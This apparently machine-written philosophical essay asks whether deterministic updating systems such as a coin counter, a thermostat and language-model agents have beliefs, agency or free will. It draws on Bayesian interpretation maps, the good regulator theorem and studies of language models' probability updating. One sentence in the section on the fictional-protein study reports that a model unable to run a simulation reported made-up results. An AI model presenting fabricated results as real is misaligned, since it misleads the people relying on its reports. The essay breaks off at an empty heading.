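# Free will, agency and belief updating in deterministic systems

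## Determinism, updating on input and four separate questions

In a deterministic system, such as a pocket calculator, the present state and input fix the next state and the output. Many deterministic systems also keep a record of some part of the world and revise it when new information comes in, which is roughly what people do when they learn. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has beliefs, whether it acts, whether it could have free will, and whether it has any awareness.

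A machine keeps a running count of heads and tails as someone shows it the results of coin tosses one at a time, and it displays the share of heads. After seven heads and three tails the display reads 0.70, and another head raises it to 0.73. A person watching the same coin might also come to expect heads a little more. What would it take to call this machine a believer, an agent, free, or aware?

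Belief, agency, free will and awareness raise four separate questions. The question about belief is whether the two numbers represent something about the coin or are merely useful to an onlooker, though theories of belief differ on what else is required. An agent is usually defined as something that acts on its beliefs to pursue goals, and the counter has no obvious goal. Free will is the control over one's choices that people usually think moral responsibility requires. Awareness can mean access, where information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, or phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it is like to be the system. Someone could argue that a machine with a display has access and still find it absurd to call it phenomenally conscious.

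A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. We can at least describe a system that forms beliefs but never acts on them. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports the view that some organisms are capable of genuine agency without having mental representations. In *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018) credits bacteria, oak trees and ants with a simple autonomy that requires sensitivity to their surroundings but nothing like consciousness. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, separates free will from consciousness with two imaginary cases: a "philosophical zombie" that chooses and controls its actions without feeling anything, and a passive "experience machine" that feels things but has no control.

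Some philosophers reject these separations and hold that agency requires consciousness. If they are right, the questions are linked, but they have to argue for the link. Most writers agree that free will requires agency. Moral responsibility probably requires something more, since List thinks that great apes may well have free will without the capacity for moral thought that would make them blameworthy.

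### The update function

An updating system of this kind fits in one line:

next state = u(state, input)

The update function u is a fixed rule. For the coin counter, the state is a pair (h, t), and u takes (h, t) to (h + 1, t) when the input is heads and to (h, t + 1) when it is tails. A second fixed rule turns the state into an output, in this case the number on the display.

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an even smaller example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A wheel with three positions clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. Three positions and two lever settings make six cases, so a table with six entries fully describes how the wheel moves. The Manchester computer of Turing's day had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states. Nobody could write out a table that large, but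 the computer was the same type of machine as the wheel.

A machine with a fixed rule u can still learn, because learning changes its state. Turing raised the puzzle of how a machine's rules can change if they already describe completely how it will react. He answered that learning changes only more modest rules, which hold temporarily. These rules are part of the state. Suppose the coin counter also has a lamp that lights whenever heads are in the lead. A head leaves the lamp dark when the state is (2, 5) but turns it on when the state is (5, 5). The input and u are the same in both cases, but the state differs because it depends on the earlier tosses. In a computer the state can hold whole lists of instructions, so experience can change much of what the machine does without changing u.

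Philosophers who write about free will usually use "determinism" to mean a claim about the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it as the claim that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. Compatibilists think free will can exist if this is true, and incompatibilists think it cannot. A system can be deterministic even if the world is not. The coin counter is deterministic even if the tosses are not, because its rule determines only what happens after a toss comes in. Whether the world is deterministic remains open. Quantum mechanics is the usual reason for doubting it, but some interpretations, including many-worlds and David Bohm's, are fully deterministic. Determinism is much easier to check in a program, because an engineer can restore the same state, feed in the same input and see whether the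 same output comes back.

### Prediction, fate and control by others

A deterministic system can be impossible to predict in practice. If a frictionless billiard table has a convex obstacle on it, two shots that start out almost identical will follow very different paths after a few bounces. Newton's laws fix both paths, but no player could measure a shot finely enough to forecast its tenth bounce. Determinism is easy to confuse with predictability, partly because its most famous statement combines them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant and could compute the whole future from them, but this intelligence is only an illustration of determinism.

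Even a machine without this sensitivity can be unpredictable. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they hadn't tried. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic, and predictability is a poor sign that choice is missing. List, for example, dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink at every restaurant. Friends can predict the order because they know the reason for it.

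Fatalism is a different mistake. According to the ancient Lazy Argument, there is no point in calling a doctor when you are ill, because it has always been true either that you will recover or that you will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* sets out a good reply from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate governs every event. He argued that a few outcomes, such as the eventual death of every mortal, will happen whatever anyone does, but most depend on their causes. If you are fated to recover through treatment, you are also fated to seek it, and it is still true that you would have died without it.

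The update function illustrates the same point. A fated reading on the coin counter would come up whatever the tosses were, but the actual reading is a function of the tosses, and changing one toss changes the reading.

Writers distinguish fatalism from determinism in different ways. The encyclopedia's entry on causal determinism describes fatalism as the view that events are destined to occur no matter what we do. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) rejects that description and holds that fatalism makes no reference to causation. It adds that all fatalists deny free will, while some determinists affirm it. On either account, a determined action can still make a difference to what follows. But Chrysippus did not show that the patient could have stayed at home. The Stoics denied that people have the power to choose between opposite actions, and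 their critic Carneades insisted that without this power our actions are not really up to us.

The third confusion, between causation and control, upsets people most. If the distant past fixes everything you do, it can seem that something is controlling you. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, answers that causation and control are different, and points to remote control and ballistic trajectories. Someone who flies a model aeroplane by radio watches where it goes and corrects its course. Someone who throws a stone causes its flight but can't correct for a gust of wind after letting go. Control requires an aim, some information about how things are going and a means of adjusting them. If determinism is true, the state of the universe a thousand years ago fixed what you had for breakfast, but nobody then was monitoring what you did and correcting it. A deterministic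 device can also exercise control, at least in the engineer's sense, as a thermostat does over the temperature of a room.

This is less reassuring for built machines, because they do have designers and operators. The householder, for example, does set the thermostat. Determinism does not settle whether a goal that someone else installed can count as the system's own, which is a separate dispute.

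### Why a random number generator is not enough

One natural response to the worry that fixed rules leave no room for free will is to add randomness. In the third century BC, Epicurus supposed that atoms occasionally swerve for no reason and that this frees living things from necessity, though it is unclear how. Turing described a computer "with a random element", in effect one that can throw a die, and remarked that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, though he would not use the phrase himself.

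The present-day case is a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a separate routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. In the notation above, the system gains one more argument:

next state = u(state, input, r)

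where r is the random number. Usually r comes from a generator that is deterministic in its turn, so that the same starting number, or seed, always gives the same sequence. Count the generator's seed as part of the state and the whole system is deterministic again. One could take r from a physical source of noise instead, but a user would see no difference. Turing made the same observation about a machine that takes its "dice throws" from the digits of pi: watching it will not normally tell you whether it has a random element. If free will came with real randomness, then of two machines with the same behaviour one might have it and the other lack it.

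A more serious difficulty is that the model does not explain the result of a random draw. Suppose a model handles refund requests and, for one request, gives a probability of 0.7 to paying and 0.3 to refusing. If we restore the same state a thousand times and let it run, it will pay in roughly 700 runs and refuse in the rest. The model is identical in every run before the draw, so nothing about it explains why this customer got the money rather than a refusal. Philosophers call this a rollback argument, and *A New Role for Rollbacks* explains that such arguments are usually meant to show how arbitrary an undetermined action looks. The deterministic part of the model does set the probabilities. If the choice is the system's own in any sense, the draw does not make it so.

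Randomness does not always take responsibility away either. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, imagines that you must answer three questions correctly to save the world, and that a quantum event decides each time whether you answer with a hand button or a foot pedal. Your movements are undetermined, but you still deserve credit for the answers. The example favors this conclusion a little too much, since chance settles only which limb you use. Dennett judges the case differently when chance produces the intention itself. He argues that an intention with no cause would feel foreign to the person who had it, as in alien hand syndrome, where a hand moves without the person meaning it to.

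None of this refutes incompatibilism, since one can hold that free will requires indeterminism and still agree that indeterminism is not sufficient for it. Anyone who takes this view must then explain what else free will requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* says that if determinism rules out free will, it is "far from obvious how indeterminism would help".

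### Six test systems

Definitions of belief or agency are easier to judge against particular cases. The six cases here are ordered by how many people call them minds, from almost nobody to almost everybody.

| System | Takes in | Stores | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | A target range and whether the heating is on | Switches the heating on below the range and off above it |
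| Coin counter | Heads or tails, one toss at a time | Two running totals | Displays the share of heads |
| Chess program | The opponent's moves | The position, the rules and a formula for scoring positions | Searches possible moves and plays the one with the best score |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Bumps, distances and battery level | A map of the rooms and of the floor already covered | Drives, cleans and returns to its charger |
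| Language model run as an agent | A task in words and the results of its own commands | Fixed numerical weights from training and a growing text record of the task | Writes text, some of which other software carries out as searches, file edits or messages |
| Adult human | Sights, sounds, speech and bodily sensations | Memories, opinions, wants, habits and plans | Moves, talks, deliberates and makes promises |

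An engineer can build any of the first five to be strictly deterministic, including the language model if the seed is fixed. Nobody knows whether the human is deterministic. The human is on the list as a check, because a definition on which no adult human ever believes or does anything is probably wrong. The thermostat is a check against definitions that are too broad, but a weaker one, because some philosophers accept that a thermostat has a few beliefs.

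The coin counter's record grows with every toss, but its display affects nothing unless someone reads it. The thermostat changes the room's temperature even though it stores almost no information about past readings.

### Two quick inferences

People tend to reach a conclusion about such systems in one step, in both directions. The first inference, "it is determined, so it is not an agent", is very tempting. In *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI*, Albert Yuan (2026) quotes the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who says that when she teaches Newton's laws of motion, students leave a class about billiard balls and planets feeling that their choices no longer belong to them. The inference needs a second premise, usually unstated, that nothing whose behaviour has been fixed by earlier states and inputs can act. This premise is stronger than what most incompatibilists defend, since their thesis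 is about free will, and something can be an agent without having free will.

The second inference is that a system chooses because it changes its mind on evidence. People readily draw this inference about a language model that withdraws an answer when a user points out an error, but it applies equally well to the coin counter when its display moves from 0.70 to 0.73. Saying that a system "changes its mind" assumes that it has beliefs to change. Saying that it "chooses" adds that it has options, and presumably a goal that favours one of them. The inference therefore depends on the assumption that revising a record in response to evidence is a kind of choosing. That is not obvious even for people, who seldom have much say in whether to believe it is raining when they see rain at the window.

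## When an internal state that updates is a belief

If people rarely choose what to believe, a fixed rule for revising beliefs is no obvious threat to having them. In fact the best-known theory of how beliefs ought to change is a fixed rule. Bayes's rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, starts from a prior, the probabilities that someone gives to rival hypotheses before seeing a piece of evidence. It returns a posterior, the probabilities they should have afterwards:

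posterior(h) = prior(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

P(e | h) is how probable the evidence e would be if hypothesis h were true. P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of prior(h) × P(e | h) over all the hypotheses. The formula involves no chance or discretion, so two people who start with the same prior and agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence must end with the same posterior. The rule therefore has the form of the update function u, with the prior as the state and the evidence as the input, and a perfectly Bayesian believer would be a deterministic updater.

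A device whose states change in step with Bayes's rule does not necessarily have beliefs. The coin counter is a good test case because its states very nearly follow the rule.

### Two coin machines

Suppose you know nothing about a coin and treat every possible bias, from never landing heads to always landing heads, as equally likely. After h heads and t tails, Bayes's rule makes the probability density of a bias x proportional to x^h × (1 − x)^t, and the chance of heads on the next toss works out as

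(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After seven heads and three tails, the Bayesian forecast is 8/12, or 0.667, but the counter displays 0.70. After a single head, the counter would display 1.00, while the formula gives 0.667. Still, the calculation needs only the two stored totals, and they update correctly. A new head multiplies the density by x, which is the same as raising h by one. An engineer could make the machine show 0.667 by changing only the display rule and leaving u alone.

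A smaller machine stores a single number, heads minus tails. It can't estimate an arbitrary bias, since it is in the same state after 7 heads and 3 tails as after 52 heads and 48 tails. But suppose the coin can only be one of two kinds, equally likely at the start, which land heads with probability 0.7 and 0.3. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the difference. With a difference of 4, the odds are (7/3)^4, about 29.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.967 that this is the 0.7 coin.

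### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) turns this way of reading a machine into a general definition. An interpretation map assigns a belief to every state of the machine, and a model gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. The map is consistent if, after any input, applying Bayes's rule to the belief assigned to the machine's present state gives the belief assigned to its next state.

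When the states, inputs and hypotheses are finite in number, the condition is one equation. Write B(h | y) for the probability that the map gives to hypothesis h when the machine is in state y, and let y′ be any state that the machine can enter from y on input s. Then

B(h | y) × P(s | h) = P(s | y) × B(h | y′)

where P(s | y) is the probability of the input by the lights of state y, again a sum over the hypotheses. Dividing both sides by P(s | y) gives Bayes's rule. The difference machine passes. At a difference of 0 the map gives the 0.7 coin a probability of 0.5, and a head is 0.7 probable on that hypothesis, so the left side is 0.35. Overall a head is 0.5 probable, and at a difference of 1 the map gives the 0.7 coin a probability of 0.7, so the right side is 0.35 too.

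Whether a given map is consistent is a matter of fact that anyone can settle by studying how the machine changes state, but a machine usually has several consistent maps. The counter that stores both totals also fixes the difference between them, so an interpreter can use only the difference and read the counter as deciding between two coins. In the state (7, 3), this two-coin reading gives heads a probability of 0.687 on the next toss, close to the 0.667 given by the any-bias reading, which allows the coin to have any bias. In the state (52, 48), the two-coin reading still gives 0.687, while the any-bias reading gives 0.520. An interpreter could also choose biases of 0.75 and 0.25 for the two coins, as Virgo and colleagues do in their own example, and a difference of 4 would then mean odds of 81 to 1. The way the machine works doesn't favour any of these readings over the others.

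The condition also leaves out the machine's surroundings, so a consistent reasoner can be badly wrong. If the difference machine were given a fair coin, a difference of 10 in either direction would be unremarkable after 100 tosses. On the two-coin reading, the machine would then hold odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 in favour of one of two false hypotheses, even though it had updated flawlessly. This is a point in favour of the definition, because a theory of belief has to allow for false beliefs. But what counts as an error depends on the reading. On the any-bias reading, the same tosses would leave the full counter with a roughly correct belief.

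Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states carry the same belief, and some machines have no other. If an input can send a machine at random into any of several states, those states must all carry the same belief, because Bayes's rule gives only one posterior. A finite machine that can jump from any state to any state on any input therefore has only trivial interpretations. Enough randomness in a machine's own workings can prevent it from being interpreted as a learner, but determinism does not.

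The condition is weaker than it looks because it doesn't limit how a belief may change after an input that had zero probability. Even the thermostat meets it if "heating on" is interpreted as certainty that the room is cold and "heating off" as certainty that it is warm. A temperature inside the target range changes neither the state nor the belief. A temperature above the range while the heating is on has zero probability under the current belief, so any new belief is allowed, including certainty that the room is warm. The thermostat therefore counts as a consistent Bayesian, although it is always certain and regularly receives inputs that its belief ruled out. Virgo and colleagues compare this gap to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction, and they suggest that stricter definitions could close it.

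### The good regulator theorem

The interpretation maps for the coin machines involve no action. If a system does act, can its success in controlling something show that it has an internal model of that thing? In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that any good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Their proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex, and researchers have since built many simple robots that do their job without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem that holds for all good regulators but uses a weaker notion of model.

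Their set-up has two parts, an agent and an environment, that affect each other in steps. The agent's state x determines its action and changes with its sensor input. The environment's state y changes with the agent's action and determines the next sensor value. An observer picks a good set G of pairs (x, y) that count as acceptable. For a thermostat, G might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of pairs that the combined system never leaves once inside.

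Having a model, in their sense, means having beliefs that update properly. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. The observer assigns to each agent state x the set of environment states that the agent does not rule out. After the agent acts and receives a sensor value, the belief assigned to its new state must include every environment state that remains possible. It may include others, since the agent is allowed to forget.

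The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs about its environment, and as believing at every step that things are acceptable. The proof is short because R defines the beliefs. In state x, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. If R pairs "heating on" with temperatures from 19 to 22 degrees, then "heating on" is the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Defined this way, the beliefs update consistently exactly when the system never leaves R.

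This makes the theorem general, but also weak evidence that a system has any internal representation. A doorstop has one state and no sensors, yet it succeeds in holding the door. By the theorem it has a model, but the belief that goes with its single state never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs shift with every clue and who could not solve the case otherwise. They leave the interesting question of how far a system's beliefs vary with its state to future work.

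They are also explicit that these beliefs depend heavily on an observer, who has to choose which part of the world is the agent, what it is trying to do and which set R to use. The beliefs therefore "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". Most assignments of beliefs would fail the condition, and the patterns that let one succeed are real, so the choice is not arbitrary. Still, this account does not fully answer whether the thermostat itself believes anything.

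### Theories of belief that ask for more

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a way to choose between interpretations. He observed that many things carry information but cannot be wrong. The rings of a tree indicate its age, but a missing ring is not an error. A fuel gauge, however, has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so when it sticks, it misrepresents the level. For Dretske, a state represents something if it has the function of indicating it, and error is a failure to perform that function. Someone made the coin counter to count tosses, so if the mechanism jams and misses a head, the total is wrong, whichever interpretation map an onlooker prefers. Virgo and colleagues similarly allow that a designer's intention, or natural selection, might single out one interpretation.

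Dretske would call a representation a belief only if it also helps control what the system does and acquired this role because of what it indicates, typically through learning. The counter's totals control only a display, and their function comes entirely from the people who made and use the machine, so by his standard the counter can misrepresent the tosses but has no beliefs about them.

Dispositional theories give the same result for a different reason. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take Robert Stalnaker's version as typical. On his view, you believe that P if you are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. The counter has no desires, so on this view it has no beliefs, and more memory would not change that. The thermostat comes closer to having a belief, although it stores less. If we count its target range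 as a desire, it switches the heating on or off in the way that would satisfy that desire if its sensor reading were correct.

Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory is more demanding. It includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when P turns out to be false. He treats a system with only some of the relevant dispositions as a borderline believer, but the counter has too few to be even a borderline case. Dennett counts a system as a believer if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. He has little reason to include the counter either, since everything it does can already be predicted from its two totals.

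Donald Davidson's view is the most restrictive here, which is surprising, because he also thought that there is nothing more to belief than what a fully informed interpreter could discover. But the interpreter has to make sense of many connected beliefs at once. Nobody can believe that a coin is biased without having many other beliefs about coins, tosses and chance, and the counter has none of these. Davidson also held that a believer needs the concept of belief, and so must understand that a belief can be mistaken, which he thought requires language. The counter can be wrong without understanding that it can be. This view also denies beliefs to dogs and babies, and many philosophers take that as a reason to reject it.

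So the counter has beliefs only on the theory that a consistent interpretation is enough. Language models are harder to classify, especially when other software gives them a memory and lets them act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents of this kind in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept a written record of what it had observed, which the language model consulted to make plans. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the record play the role of beliefs because they combine with goals to guide action. This is a good argument on Stalnaker's theory, but someone who shares Schwitzgebel's view can reply that, without conscious experience, these agents are borderline cases at best.

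### Whether language models have beliefs to revise

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue, against a common objection, that training a language model only to predict text does not rule out its having beliefs. They say that keeping track of what is true may be one of the best ways to predict text, much as natural selection rewarded only reproduction and still produced animals with beliefs. Whether a particular model contains states that do this is, in their view, an empirical question. They propose that such a state should be accurate, coherent with the model's other states, uniform across subjects and used in producing the output.

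Most experiments test coherence, and many of them use "belief" in a thin sense. *BASIL* (2025), for example, defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates researchers elicit from it and makes no claim about its internal states. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies a slightly stricter test, checking whether the model also answers correctly about neighbouring facts, which is a small-scale version of Davidson's web.

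One test of coherence that needs no outside standard of accuracy is whether a forecast stays the same, on average, after the system counts an imaginary toss drawn from that forecast. On the any-bias reading, the coin counter at (7, 3) forecasts heads with probability 8/12. The forecast rises to 9/13 if the imaginary toss is a head and falls to 8/13 if it is a tail, which has probability 4/12. The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 8/12. This is called the martingale property, and it should hold because a made-up toss gives no new information about the coin.

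Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 tosses and had it continue the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner for continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more drifted out of that range when the continuation was 100 tosses long. The researchers concluded that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights, is not Bayesian.

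A later result suggests the failure may not be permanent. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues point out that level averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not guarantee it.

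Other experiments compare a model's updates with the correct ones. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested initially favoured heads. Models without extra training to follow instructions gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Listing actual tosses in the prompt changed their estimates much more than stating the bias did. The researchers then changed the coin halfway through, with 50 tosses at a bias of 0.75 followed by 50 at 0.25. The models behaved much like a counter that slightly shrinks its totals for heads and tails before adding each new toss, so that older tosses count for less. This is sensible if the coin's bias sometimes changes, but it discards evidence if the bias is fixed.

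*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) kept the coin the same for 100 tosses and compared seven language models, with 3 to 70 billion weights each, against the formula (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). The models usually updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The coin counter, with its display rule changed, would get a perfect score on this test. A system can evidently be an exact Bayesian about coins while barely having beliefs, and it would be odd to deny that language models have beliefs merely because they are less exact.

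The same mixture appears with subjects closer to ordinary opinion. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured, for instance, how far the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" moved a model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, and compared this shift with the one the model's own probabilities required. Over 6,460 cases, the correlation between actual and required shifts ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion weights. But every model moved too little. The slope relating actual to required shifts would be 1 for exact updating, but it lay between 0.30 and 0.48 in the models the paper tabulates.

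All these tests take the model's probabilities directly, without letting it reason first, and this makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments. Each model was given all the relevant probabilities in its prompt, and had to choose experiments and update its probabilities after each result. Without written reasoning, five open models did badly even where a simple formula gives the answer. By the end they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal agent.

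In a harder version of the task, no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but it could not run one and reported made-up results. When the researchers let it execute code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal agent. The general claim that language models cannot update correctly is out of date.

Correct updating of this kind does not yet amount to belief. A student can compute the posterior for a fictional protein in an exam and believe nothing about fictional proteins. A better test of belief is how a model answers questions about the real world at different times. Filbry and colleagues also asked for probabilities of related future events and checked for Dutch books, sets of bets that look fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. A Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities break the basic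 laws of probability. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book in almost every test. When they asked them in a single conversation, 10 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sets did, as did one of Gemma's 30. They attribute this to the model having no lasting representation that all its conversations share.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the bare model has opinions, since we expect a person's view of an election to last from one conversation to the next. It is less serious for a model run as an agent with a written record, because the record lasts. Even within one conversation, a model can lack a settled view. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no. Its internal state could drift from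 one target to another without its answers contradicting each other. But incoherence alone does not prove that a model has no beliefs. As *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) observes, someone can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a consistent set of probabilities, and most people probably do.

The remaining question is about use, which Dretske also cared about. It is whether the model contains a state that tracks something and affects the output because it does so. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in a model that recommends flights, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, the model suggests one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred, so it can gradually work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers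 compared two copies of Gemma 2 9B. One had learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its reasonable wrong guesses when evidence was thin. The other had learned from the users' true choices. The first copy agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent, while the original model was close to the one in three expected by chance.

They then used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. The probes recovered probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies, and more accurately from the one with Bayesian training. Probes show only that the information is present, so the researchers also altered the activity directly. When they inserted a different prior about the user into the Bayesian-trained copy, its recommendations changed to some extent, though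 no single layer or word position carried the effect. When they moved that copy's encoded beliefs into the copy trained on true choices, the second copy's recommendations improved, but only part of the way. The copy trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected.

The evidence is partial. For example, a closer match between the probed beliefs and the ideal ones did not predict recommendations closer to the ideal. But an internal state that tracks a user's preferences, was shaped by training to do so and changes what the system recommends goes well beyond anything in the coin counter. It comes fairly close to meeting Dretske's requirements for a belief.

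## What an agent needs besides beliefs

A flight recommender that has worked out what a user likes could use that information to suggest the best flight or the worst one. The information is the same in both cases, so something else, such as a goal, must determine which one it suggests. The coin counter updates its totals after every toss, but it has no goal that the updates serve.

Philosophers describe what is missing in terms of direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list. The shopper went wrong in what he did, so he can't fix his mistake by crossing out "butter". In his case "the mistake is in the performance", a phrase that Anscombe borrowed from Aristotle,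 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*.

Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should change when they don't match the world. Goals are like the shopper's list because someone who has a goal tries to change the world to match it. The coin counter has only belief-like states. The thermostat's target range works like a goal, because when the room is too cold, the thermostat heats the room instead of lowering the range.

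David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that belief alone never moves anyone to act. For example, someone who learns that the last train leaves at ten will hurry only if she wants to get home. Some of his critics reply that certain beliefs motivate by themselves. A woman who believes that she ought to visit her brother in hospital may go without any separate wish to do so. Hume's defenders answer that she must also want to do what she ought. This dispute is hard to settle, but it concerns beliefs about what to do. The counter's totals are about a coin, and neither side thinks that beliefs of that sort move anyone on their own.

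Active inference, a theory of action from neuroscience, gives goals the same mathematical form as predictions but uses them differently. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a goal in this theory as a probability distribution over the observations that an agent would like to receive. In Levine's example, a creature's distribution is concentrated almost entirely at a body temperature of 37°C. Cold then counts as a surprise, which the creature reduces by wearing a coat. Cold weather changes what the creature predicts, but its goal stays at 37°C. If the theory used the creature's own predictions in place of the goal, the creature would avoid surprise by going to the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room.

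### Whether judging is already acting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency sets out an argument, associated with Galen Strawson, that thoughts are hardly ever actions. To do something intentionally, you have to intend to do it. So to think intentionally that a coin is biased, you would have to intend to think that it is biased, and by then you would already have had the thought. This argument challenges the view that a system already acts when it revises a belief, which is a natural view because judging, considering and deciding all sound like actions.

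Alfred Mele answers that the intention can be less specific. Someone choosing between two jobs intends to settle which one to take, and doesn't need to intend in advance to choose a particular one. This seems right, and it means that weighing evidence can be an action, because the person is trying to settle a question. The coin counter, however, adds one to a total whenever a toss comes in, whether or not there is anything to settle.

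Pamela Hieronymi's view is harder to answer. She thinks that we exercise a kind of agency whenever we settle what to believe, even though we don't believe things at will. We have "evaluative" control over our beliefs, which we exercise by forming and revising our take on things. On this view, a system with beliefs and no goals might be an agent of a sort, but it would still do nothing for the sake of anything. People don't believe that it is raining in order to bring something about, and if they tried to, the belief would probably not last once they looked outside and saw no rain.

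Looking out of the window, however, is plainly an action. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) calls inquiry "a form of agency". Inquiry needs a goal, so even if a good believer has to inquire, beliefs alone are not enough for it. This is easiest to see if we give the coin counter a goal.

### A counter that bets

Suppose an engineer makes the counter display the Bayesian forecast and lets it place an even-money bet of one dollar on the next toss. If p is the forecast probability of heads, a bet on heads wins a dollar with probability p and loses a dollar with probability 1 − p, so it is worth

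p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

After seven heads and three tails, p is 8/12, so a bet on heads is worth about +0.33 dollars and a bet on tails about −0.33. Calculating these values doesn't give the machine a reason to make either bet. With the same totals and forecast, it bets on heads if the engineer adds the goal of making money and on tails if the engineer adds the goal of losing it.

An onlooker who sees only a bet on heads cannot tell whether the machine expects heads and is trying to win, or expects tails and is trying to lose. Levine points out that, more generally, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal. Belief and goal contribute separately to what a system does, but nobody can infer either one from behaviour without further assumptions.

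Suppose the machine can pay to see one more toss before it bets. At seven heads and three tails, paying would waste money, because the machine would bet on heads whatever the result. At five heads and five tails, a bet on either side is worth nothing. One more toss would raise the forecast to 7/13 for whichever side came up, and a bet on that side would be worth 1/13 of a dollar, so a machine with the goal of making money should pay up to 7 cents to see the toss. Seeing another toss would be worth nothing to the original counter, because it does nothing that a better forecast could improve.

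An engineer could also make learning the goal. Levine explains that an agent in active inference values information directly, while an ordinary expected-utility maximiser values it only for what it helps to obtain. A curious counter might pay for another toss even with the count at seven to three. But curiosity is also a goal, and the original counter lacks it too.

So far the machine's bets have not affected what it observes. Suppose there are now two tables, and the machine starts at the first and may place one bet each evening. The coin at the first table has landed heads seven times out of ten, and the coin at the second has landed heads eight times out of eight, which gives a forecast of 9/10 and a bet worth 0.80. Moving to the second table costs 0.20. The machine can bet at the first table, for +0.33, or pay to move and then bet, for 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60. If it compared only immediate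 results, it would take the 0.33 and never move. A machine that moves accepts a loss for a later gain, and its move determines which coin it will observe next.

### Reasons as causes

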